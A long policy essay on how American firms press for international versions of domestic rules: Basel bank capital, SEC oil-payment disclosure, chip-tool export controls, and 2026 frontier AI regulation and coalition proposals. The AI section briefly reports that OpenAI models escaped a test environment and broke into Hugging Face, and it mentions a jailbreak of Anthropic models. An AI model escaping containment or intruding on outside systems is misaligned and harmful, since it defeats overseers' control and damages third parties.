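On the usual account, the Basel Accord solved a problem that no country could solve alone. A country that raises its capital requirements loses business to countries that don't, so all of them keep requirements too low, and a large bank failure in one country can spread to the others. A common minimum therefore leaves every country better off.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this explanation. They argue that politicians sometimes propose international rules to escape a dilemma at home, and that such rules can be meant to take money from foreigners. American legislators were caught between angry voters and banks. A purely domestic rule would have satisfied the voters at the banks' expense, so extending it internationally let legislators shift some of the cost to Japanese banks. In their account, governments reached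 agreement "only after the United States used financial market power" to rule out the status quo.

The pressure on Japan is evidence against the idea that everyone gained, but it doesn't refute it, because a country can benefit from a common rule and still hold out for better terms, especially if its banks have the most capital to raise. The Bank of England wrote that the case for convergence had strengthened on "both prudential and competitive grounds", and there is no need to assume that either was a cover for the other.

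If the Accord was meant to take business from Japanese banks, investors didn't expect it to work. Wagster compared how bank share prices moved when news of the Accord came out with how they would otherwise have been expected to move. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent, and he found no significant effect for shareholders in other countries' banks. He concludes that the Accord failed to remove the Japanese banks' price advantage.

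A gain that large for the banks with the least capital is surprising. Another share-price study, *The wealth effects of the risk-based capital requirement in banking* (1990), found that large banks generally lost value when the Basel Committee announced its plan, and that those furthest below the new minimum lost the most. Japanese bank shares were also rising fast in the late 1980s for reasons unrelated to Basel, so the exact 31.63 percent figure deserves some caution.

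The terms of the Accord plausibly explain at least some of the gain. Japanese banks owned large amounts of stock in other companies, and the Accord let them count 45 percent of the unrealised profit on it as capital. In a study of Japan's implementation of the Accord, Quillin argues that Japan had a lot of influence over the final draft and that investors saw the result as a victory for its banks. Investors may have feared much harsher terms. Wagster's earlier thesis, *Capital market evidence regarding the implementation of the Basle Accord of 1988* (1992), treated the discretion left to national regulators as a central concern for the Accord's goals.

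Counting unrealised share profits as capital hurt Japanese banks when share prices fell. If a bank's unrealised profits dropped from ¥1 trillion to ¥500 billion, it lost ¥225 billion of capital, enough to support about ¥2.8 trillion of company loans. Tokyo share prices fell by almost 40 percent in 1990, and Japanese banks cut back their lending abroad over the following years. American banks therefore faced less competition, but largely because of the crash rather than the negotiated rules.

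The stability account has some support too. Large banks in the main industrial countries held more capital, relative to risk, in the mid-1990s than in 1988, but it is harder to show that the Accord caused this. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a research review for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) asked whether banks would have held as much capital without the fixed minimum. A bank can also raise its ratio by lending less, which makes the bank safer but doesn't help its borrowers.

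Oatley and Nabors seem right that American politics explains why the United States pushed for the Accord when it did. Their account of what the Accord achieved is weaker. American banks got what a bound firm asks for, a common rule that covered their main rivals, but investors doubted that it would win them any business.

### Oil companies and disclosure

Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments, so that people in countries such as Angola could see how much money their rulers received. Magner (2021) traces the idea to earlier transparency initiatives. The best known was voluntary for countries, but once a country joined, every company operating there had to report.

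In August 2012, the SEC issued its regulation requiring companies to publish their payments for each project, starting with those made from October 2013. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Court Vacates SEC Rule on Resource Extraction Payments and Remands to Commission*, most would have filed their first reports by the end of May 2014.

This regulation applied to companies with shares listed in the United States, whatever their nationality. It therefore covered BP, Shell and PetroChina, which were all listed in New York. The competitors it did not cover were mostly state-owned companies without an American listing, such as Malaysia's Petronas. This left American companies in a better position than exporters had been in under the FCPA in 1977, when the law covered hardly any foreign competitors.

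The companies objected partly to the paperwork, but Venable's *DC Court Strikes SEC Rule* (2013) reports that they also feared exposing trade secrets and pricing strategies. If a company disclosed that it had paid $200 million to drill in one field, a rival might use the figure to outbid it for the next one, or another government might demand the same price. Companies also told the SEC that a few countries, including Angola and Qatar, prohibited such disclosures. If so, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and leaving one of those countries.

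Four trade associations sued to have the rule struck down, rather than asking for it to cover Petronas. Zwirb, in *Federal Court Vacates SEC's "Extraction Rule" in American Petroleum Institute v. SEC*, lists them as the American Petroleum Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Foreign Trade Council.

In July 2013 Judge John Bates struck down the SEC's rule requiring oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments (*American Petroleum Institute v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Bates 2013). He found that the SEC had made two serious mistakes. It had read the law as requiring companies to publish their reports in full, when Congress had left that question open, and it had refused without good reason to exempt countries that ban disclosure. The American Petroleum Institute's *Regulatory Overreach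 Denied* (2013) quotes Karen Harbert of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce saying the rule would have put American oil and gas companies "at a huge disadvantage around the world".

A week earlier, the European Union had adopted a very similar rule. It required public reports for each project, covered large private companies as well as listed ones, and had no exemption for countries that ban disclosure. Canada passed its own law in 2014. American companies had thus gained, without campaigning for it, much of what American exporters had spent the 1990s seeking on bribery.

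The SEC tried again in June 2016 with a similar regulation. In February 2017 Congress voided it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent regulation if the president agrees. The House voted 235 to 187 and the Senate 52 to 47, and President Trump signed the resolution that month.

### Why Europe's rule didn't change the oil companies' minds

Once the European Union had bound BP and Shell, getting rid of the American rule could give American companies an advantage over them, not just equal terms. In the earlier model, an American company still bound by the rule after 2013 would earn about 48, while one that escaped it could earn as much as 68. The European Union had therefore made repeal more attractive, at least to American companies that believed their own claims about the value of secrecy.

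The real gain was probably much smaller than 20. American companies with subsidiaries in Europe had to report some payments there anyway, and it isn't clear that publishing payments costs companies many contracts. But a smaller gain only weakens the incentive and doesn't reverse it, and the same incentive exists for any rule that other countries adopt without making their adoption conditional on everyone else's. The OECD Convention avoided this problem at the start because it took effect only after most large exporters had ratified it.

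European disclosure rules also didn't solve the problems that the companies complained about most. If Qatar expels companies that publish their payments, an American company gains little from Shell having to publish too, since a state-owned competitor can replace them both. A company that fears revealing its prices to host governments has the same fear whether or not its rivals publish.

Repeal was also unusually easy. The companies needed only one favourable judge in 2013 and a simple majority in 2017. A reporting requirement is much easier to attack in public than a ban on bribery, because opponents can say they are cutting red tape and don't have to defend secret payments.

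The oil companies also had no sunk compliance costs to protect. Exporters had already adapted to the FCPA when they backed a treaty, but no oil company had to file a report under the 2012 or 2016 regulation. Companies that sold in Europe were building reporting systems for European regulators, so they had reason to want the American rule kept to impose the same cost on their American competitors. If any of them argued for this within the American Petroleum Institute, it didn't change the Institute's position.

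Congress left Section 1504 in place, so the SEC still had to write a regulation. Its third attempt, in December 2020, let companies combine projects into much broader categories and exempted payments that foreign law forbids them to disclose. American companies therefore had a weaker rule than their European competitors.

### Toolmakers and the controls of October 2022

A few companies supply most of the complex machines used to make chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), commenting on the rule, describes it as limiting the development and production of certain chips and production equipment in China. The rule also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, so American toolmakers had to stop servicing machines they had already sold to them.

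The American companies most affected were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Their most direct foreign competitor is Tokyo Electron of Japan, which also makes machines that etch chips and coat them with thin layers of material. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto chips. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and its older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV).

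The industry had been asking for common controls before 2022. As the Biden administration took office, SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment makers, urged it to replace unilateral controls with ones shared by all the major producing countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China*. SEMI wrote that shared controls "create a level playing field" and attached charts showing which American tools had foreign equivalents.

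The association also asked for less control. In *Export Control*, its general statement on the subject, SEMI calls for restrictions to be "narrowly tailored" as well as multilateral. Its members include foreign toolmakers, which probably would not want a campaign to bind them. Asking for both suits all the members, since they can agree that controls should be narrow even if they disagree about making them multilateral.

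### Why a sales ban is different

A firm bound by export controls has less reason to want the rule extended to foreign competitors than a firm bound by a rule that raises its costs. A manufacturer that stops paying bribes can win its contracts back once its rivals stop too, but a toolmaker barred from selling to a Chinese factory still can't sell to it after its rivals are barred.

Suppose a toolmaker earns 50 without controls, including 20 from Chinese factories that the rule puts off limits. Under the unilateral rule it earns 30. Extension doesn't return the 20, but it stops rivals from using Chinese profits to develop better machines, and Chinese buyers would have less reason to avoid American suppliers for tools that remain legal. If those benefits are worth 4, the expected gain is 4*q* from campaigning for extension and 20*p* from campaigning for repeal. Extension is then better only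 if it is more than five times as likely to succeed as repeal, compared with 1.11 times in the basic case.

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why toolmakers might complain sincerely about foreign rivals and still put most of their effort into keeping controls narrow. They would care more about extending the controls to those rivals if sales to China made the rivals much stronger in other markets.

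The American government has a better reason to want foreign companies bound by its controls on chip-making tools than it had in the case of bribery. It could say that the FCPA kept American companies honest even if foreign companies paid bribes, but a ban on selling tools to China achieves very little if China can buy equivalent ones from Japan.

### What the allies agreed to

The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, and both adopted their own export controls in 2023. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment from July. The Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

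These controls left a gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while Applied Materials, Lam and KLA can't. Servicing can bring in up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income. The work is constant, and the companies keep staff at the factories to replace parts and recalibrate machines.

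China remains a large market for all of these companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* puts the three American companies' combined Chinese revenue at $19 billion in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34 percent. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue that year. A broader rule could take away the American firms' remaining business in China, so they had reason to be careful about asking Congress for help.

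### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House and the Senate. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would apply those controls to foreign tools that contain American technology or were made with it. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that the existing arrangement "puts American companies last". The House text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists "a level global playing field" among its aims, after closing gaps and preventing circumvention.

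Freifeld reported for Reuters that April that the first version had upset the industry in the United States and abroad, because it added new restrictions instead of only extending the old ones. Among other things, it would have banned sales of cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make, to anyone in China. The ban would have treated the two rivals equally, so a firm that only wanted equal terms should have had no objection.

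The sponsors then narrowed the bill. The new version dropped the ban on etching tools but still barred foreign companies from supplying Chinese facilities where Washington already prohibited American tools. This shifted the bill from tightening the rules for everyone towards holding foreign companies to the rules American firms already faced, which is what bound firms would be expected to want. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* calls part of the change cosmetic, since existing controls kept Chinese chipmakers from getting the etching tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

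The narrowed bill kept a ban on selling ASML's DUV immersion machines anywhere in China. No American company makes a competing machine, so the level-playing-field motive can't explain the ban, which makes sense only as an attempt to slow Chinese chipmaking. American toolmakers may even lose from it, because a Chinese factory that can't buy lithography machines has less use for American etching tools, including those it may legally buy for older kinds of chips.

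The MATCH Act would also make the main tool controls harder to undo by putting them into a statute. Since 2022 the controls have rested on Commerce Department rules that any administration can change, and the Trump administration has loosened curbs on advanced chips. With the invented numbers above, an American toolmaker would gain 4 from binding its rivals but lose its chance of getting back 20. The exchange is worthwhile only if the toolmaker thinks the chance of repeal without the bill is below 20 percent.

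Foreign opposition has been strong. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in making this argument, but ChinaTalk's analysis partly supports it. Chinese etching and coating tools are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though Chinese lithography is well behind. Chinese toolmakers could therefore still take business from Lam and Applied Materials even if the rules bound Tokyo Electron. No extension can bind the Chinese companies, because the purpose of the controls is to deny tools to China.

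The Dutch government objects to American control over Dutch exports. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US chip export control bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

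By early December 2026, the bill was part of negotiations over the annual defence legislation. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for continued limits on advanced chip technology.

### Durability, rivals and leverage

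| | Bank capital | Oil payments | Chip-making tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping the rule at home | Low after the debt crisis | High, through a court or a simple majority in Congress | Uncertain, since any administration can change the rules |
| Main unbound rivals | Large Japanese banks | State-owned companies in many countries | A few Dutch and Japanese companies, and Chinese toolmakers |
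| American leverage | Access to banking in New York | Access to American stock exchanges | American technology in foreign tools |
| What American firms sought | A common standard | An end to the regulation | Narrow controls that also bind rivals |
| Result by December 2026 | The 1988 Accord | A weaker rule than Europe's | Partial allied controls |

The durability of the rule explains fairly well what the firms asked for. Banks had little chance of repeal and asked for convergence. Oil companies could win in court and then in Congress, and they did. Toolmakers are in between, and their requests are mixed. In the oil case, though, durability depended on the regulations as well as the statute. Section 1504 has survived since 2010, but companies defeated two of the regulations meant to carry it out. A company deciding whether to seek a treaty would care about the regulation it has to follow,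 not the statute behind it.

The number of rivals seems to mainly affect how a government can negotiate. American and British regulators needed Japan above all, and the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to close the most obvious gaps in its chip controls. No similar deal was available for oil payments, because many governments owned the unlisted competitors and some of those governments preferred secrecy. The number of countries can be a misleading guide to the outcome, however, since the Basel Accord dealt with a single main rival and still gave Japanese banks terms that investors liked.

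Leverage can get a government to negotiate without determining the terms it accepts. The threat of losing access to New York and London helped bring Japan into the Basel Accord, but Japan then obtained the allowance for unrealised profits. American technology is in almost every advanced chip-making tool, so the threat in the MATCH Act may be stronger than the one Japanese banks faced. But carrying it out against an ally would also hurt the United States. ChinaTalk gives the example of 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

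Leverage does not easily explain Europe's disclosure rule. The United States did not threaten Europe to get it, and American oil companies were fighting the American law that preceded it. The European Commission cited that law when it proposed its own rule in 2011, and anti-corruption campaigners had pressed for both. A domestic rule can therefore spread because foreign governments and campaigners like it, even while the firms it was first written for are still trying to escape it.

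## The rules AI firms face and what they ask of other countries

As of December 2026, the laws on frontier AI companies mostly require them to test their models, publish their plans for severe risks and report accidents, and forbid very little. The US government disrupted Anthropic's business far more in June, when it applied export controls, an older power, to two of the company's models. American companies have spent much of the year asking for international cooperation on AI, and OpenAI was asking for it before any of the AI laws existed.

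### Rules in force in December 2026

| Rule | Companies covered | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
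| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much like California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Much like California's, plus independent audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| US pre-release framework | Companies that choose to take part | Up to 30 days of government access before release | Agreed in August 2026, unpublished |

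Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can fine the model's developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The Act also has rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, but the EU postponed those by 16 months this summer (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

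A company's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on where it offers its model, not where it is based. A Chinese developer that sells in Germany has the same duties as an American one or France's Mistral. But the Act doesn't cover the Chinese developer's sales in Brazil, and the European Commission has little power over a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

The American state laws share a set of core requirements. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, lists them in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) as a documented safety framework with public risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Illinois added the audits. In California, a company largely writes its own framework and must then follow it, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. None of this is a large burden for a company with billions in revenue.

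President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary federal scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before release. The order expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention testing, so it leaves open what officials should do with the access. In August the administration presented a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, which accepted it.

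That framework is not public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents based on reports and accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework seems to cover closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters (the "weights") private, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials reportedly want to review each model when it is nearly ready to launch, and the company's staff would have limited access to it during the review.

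### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, citing national security concerns over a reported jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic complied by switching off both models everywhere. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. By then OpenAI had agreed to release its next models, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners first.

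After that, companies could hardly treat the pre-release reviews as optional. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The companies have been more polite. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

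Of everything on this list, the June order most resembled the FCPA in 1977, because it cut Anthropic off from foreign customers while Chinese developers could still serve them. But the order banned sales, like the controls on chip-making tools, so extending it to Chinese developers would not have brought Anthropic's customers back. Anthropic instead negotiated with the Commerce Department to get its models back on the market.

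### The Chinese developers

The main rivals not bound by these rules are Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release many of their best models with open weights. Nolan writes that these releases "keep landing uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

Chinese AI companies do face rules at home. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use lawfully obtained training data and to keep out content the government forbids, including anything that threatens state power. Many services must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Some of these rules are stricter than anything in California, but they mainly concern what Chinese users will read. The 2023 rules don't apply to models offered only abroad,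 and they don't require companies to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe.

Even a brief review can use up much of a short lead. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its Chinese rivals. If it holds back a finished model for 30 days and they keep to their own schedules, it loses about a third of its lead for that release. It would lose less if it prepared for launch during the review, but it has to submit a model that is nearly ready to launch, so little preparation is left. The limits on staff access could set the company back further, because AI companies use their newest models to build the next ones.

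American developers also have a complaint that no safety rule would settle. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a better one) and of selling the resulting models for much less, with fewer safeguards.

### From a global body to a coalition of democracies

In May 2026 OpenAI favoured a global AI governance body that would include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane proposed a US-led body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. He said one way to build it was to link the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject global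 governance of AI.

Five weeks later, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, joined President Trump and other leaders for a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays what unnamed sources told CNBC about the lunch. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on the threats of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that excludes China. Altman asked for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give countries a place to cooperate.

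These are different requests, and some accounts merged them. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the technology leaders jointly proposed keeping China out of the coalition, which it compares to a "NATO for AI". The only exclusion the sources attributed to anyone was from the chip trade, which they attributed to Amodei. But Lehane told reporters afterwards that the forum was for "different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). So OpenAI had dropped China from its public description of the idea within five weeks, though Altman's wording didn't rule China out.

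Lehane added that the standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The June export order had alarmed American allies. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrea Renda, a European policy researcher, saying the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset" about it. Foreign customers who fear Washington may cut them off have a reason to buy elsewhere, and governments in Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology. Agreed standards would give OpenAI's customers some assurance of continued access, even if no Chinese company adopted them.

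The lunch produced no commitments. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, an international body he used to chair, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). A Brookings commentary urged governments to accept the companies' offer but make the standards enforceable, as national regulators did with the Basel rules on bank capital.

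### What the companies put in writing

The companies' written plans are better evidence than second-hand reports of a lunch. These plans differ more than the companies' shared talk of American leadership suggests.

In June, Anthropic's Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an outside tester examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The export order against Anthropic came within days.

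Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making tools among its members and denies them to adversaries. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allies' controls on chip-making tools up to the American level. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, which he says would be more effective and "less burdensome to industry". Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

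OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would also require evaluation of the most capable models once CAISI can handle the work. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a release, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "a sharply different answer." OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework exists, and to tighten export controls on chips.

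OpenAI wants a federal law to override the three state laws, but on paper it would take them as the starting point and add evaluations that none of them requires. The change could still lower standards if Congress passed something weak. OpenAI says it objects to a "patchwork" of laws. Like the pipeline company that wanted one federal methane rule instead of many state ones, it would have this objection even if it had no foreign competitors.

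In a July article in the *Financial Times*, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" and could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Countries would adopt the standards to get access to American models, much as shrimp exporters adopted turtle devices to get access to American buyers. China needs that access less than most countries because its own models are nearly as good. OpenAI went further in another plan, published in June, in which it wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

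On 14 July Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. He based it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. This requirement could apply "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis hoped other countries would then agree on shared standards.

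Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the global AI watchdog he had proposed to be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after he published his proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The framework that companies accepted in August differed in that government officials run it and it leaves out the open-weight models Hassabis would have included.

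| Request | Who has made it | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| A global body that includes China | OpenAI, May 2026 | They would come under common safety standards |
| A coalition that denies chips to adversaries | Amodei | They would have less computing power, but no new safety rule |
| Common testing standards among democracies | OpenAI, June 2026 | None, unless they want access to what members share |
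| A test for access to the American market | Hassabis | They would have to pass it to sell in the United States |
| One federal law in place of state laws | OpenAI | None |

Only the proposals for a global body and a market-access test would put Chinese developers under the same rule as American ones. Hassabis's test has the same weakness as the EU's Act, because an American business can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. A regulator would then have to pursue the users or the companies that host the model as well as its developer.

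OpenAI is also working on common standards that don't need a government. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical specifications for assessing models. This could save companies from repeating similar tests for each country, but the foundation can't compel anyone to use its specifications.

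### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI may soon do much of the work of AI research, which could make its capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

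They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, which would require a way to check that everyone else was doing the same. The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

More than 1,200 people had signed within about a day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from that first evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind division. The signatories were a senior group, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but a small minority of each company's employees. People who worry about AI were presumably the most likely to sign.

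The signatories also disagreed with one another in comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wanted the companies to design the mechanism before the government stepped in. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the United States and China were "all you'd need to begin with" for an agreement. Amodei, by contrast, proposed in his essay to start with democracies and keep chips from China.

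OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI was more guarded. It believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" with other developers and the open-source community. It did not repeat the employees' request for an international effort. Altman used similar language on a podcast after the Hugging Face breach, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

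In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that experts attribute the appeal to government to the risk that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The same reasoning applies in the bribery dilemma. But unlike the exporters in the 1990s, the AI companies are not yet bound by a law that makes any of them slow down. They are asking for a way to slow down together, and their American rivals matter to them at least as much as the Chinese ones.

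### Companies that want fewer rules

Four days before the staff statement, however, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent any move in Washington to ban or limit such models on safety grounds. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique.

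OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States.

The federal framework leaves out open-weight models, so it doesn't put their American developers at a disadvantage against direct competitors such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. That gives the American developers less reason to want those companies bound, and a rule that limited Chinese open-weight models could easily limit theirs as well. Some signatories also have other interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies train and run models.

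Some smaller developers told Nolan that being left out of the federal framework could hurt them in the American market, because customers might prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups don't. If certification took ten specialists, a company with 5,000 employees could easily spare them, but a start-up with 40 would lose a quarter of its staff. By Kennard's reasoning about aluminium producers, a large developer could gain from a domestic rule just because of this advantage over start-ups, whatever happened in China.

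Meta doesn't fit neatly on either side. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the code. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, attended the G7 lunch, and the company joined the White House meeting in August. A copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 62 signatories from Meta on the first day, including senior scientists. In July, Axios heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing his own plan.

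### Requests made before the rules

OpenAI began calling for oversight well before a comparable law bound it, whereas exporters campaigned for a bribery treaty after the FCPA had bound them. In early 2023, OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. That May, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, with the power to inspect the most advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment.

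When OpenAI made its proposal, no country had a binding rule for frontier models. California's law came more than two years later, and Chinese developers were well behind. No domestic rule was therefore making OpenAI lose business to foreign rivals, so a wish to stop such losses can't explain the proposal.

There are still possible explanations other than sincere concern. The European Parliament was already adding general-purpose models to the draft AI Act in May 2023, and OpenAI may have expected regulation somewhere and hoped to influence it, as DuPont did in 1986. That same month, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. A company that asks for a distant global authority while resisting a more immediate rule acts much like one that wants to delay regulation. But OpenAI didn't need to propose an authority that could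 restrict its own releases, since a vaguer call for international dialogue would have delayed regulation just as well.

OpenAI's later changes seem to follow politics more than regulation. In July 2024 Altman described a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, according to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*. In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI suggested a body that would include China, and in June, at a summit of democracies, it spoke of democratic countries. None of these changes followed a new burden on OpenAI that its foreign competitors escaped. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to talk about coalitions, which are partly a sales plan in its programme of partnerships with foreign governments. A document for that programme lists building an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" among its principles.

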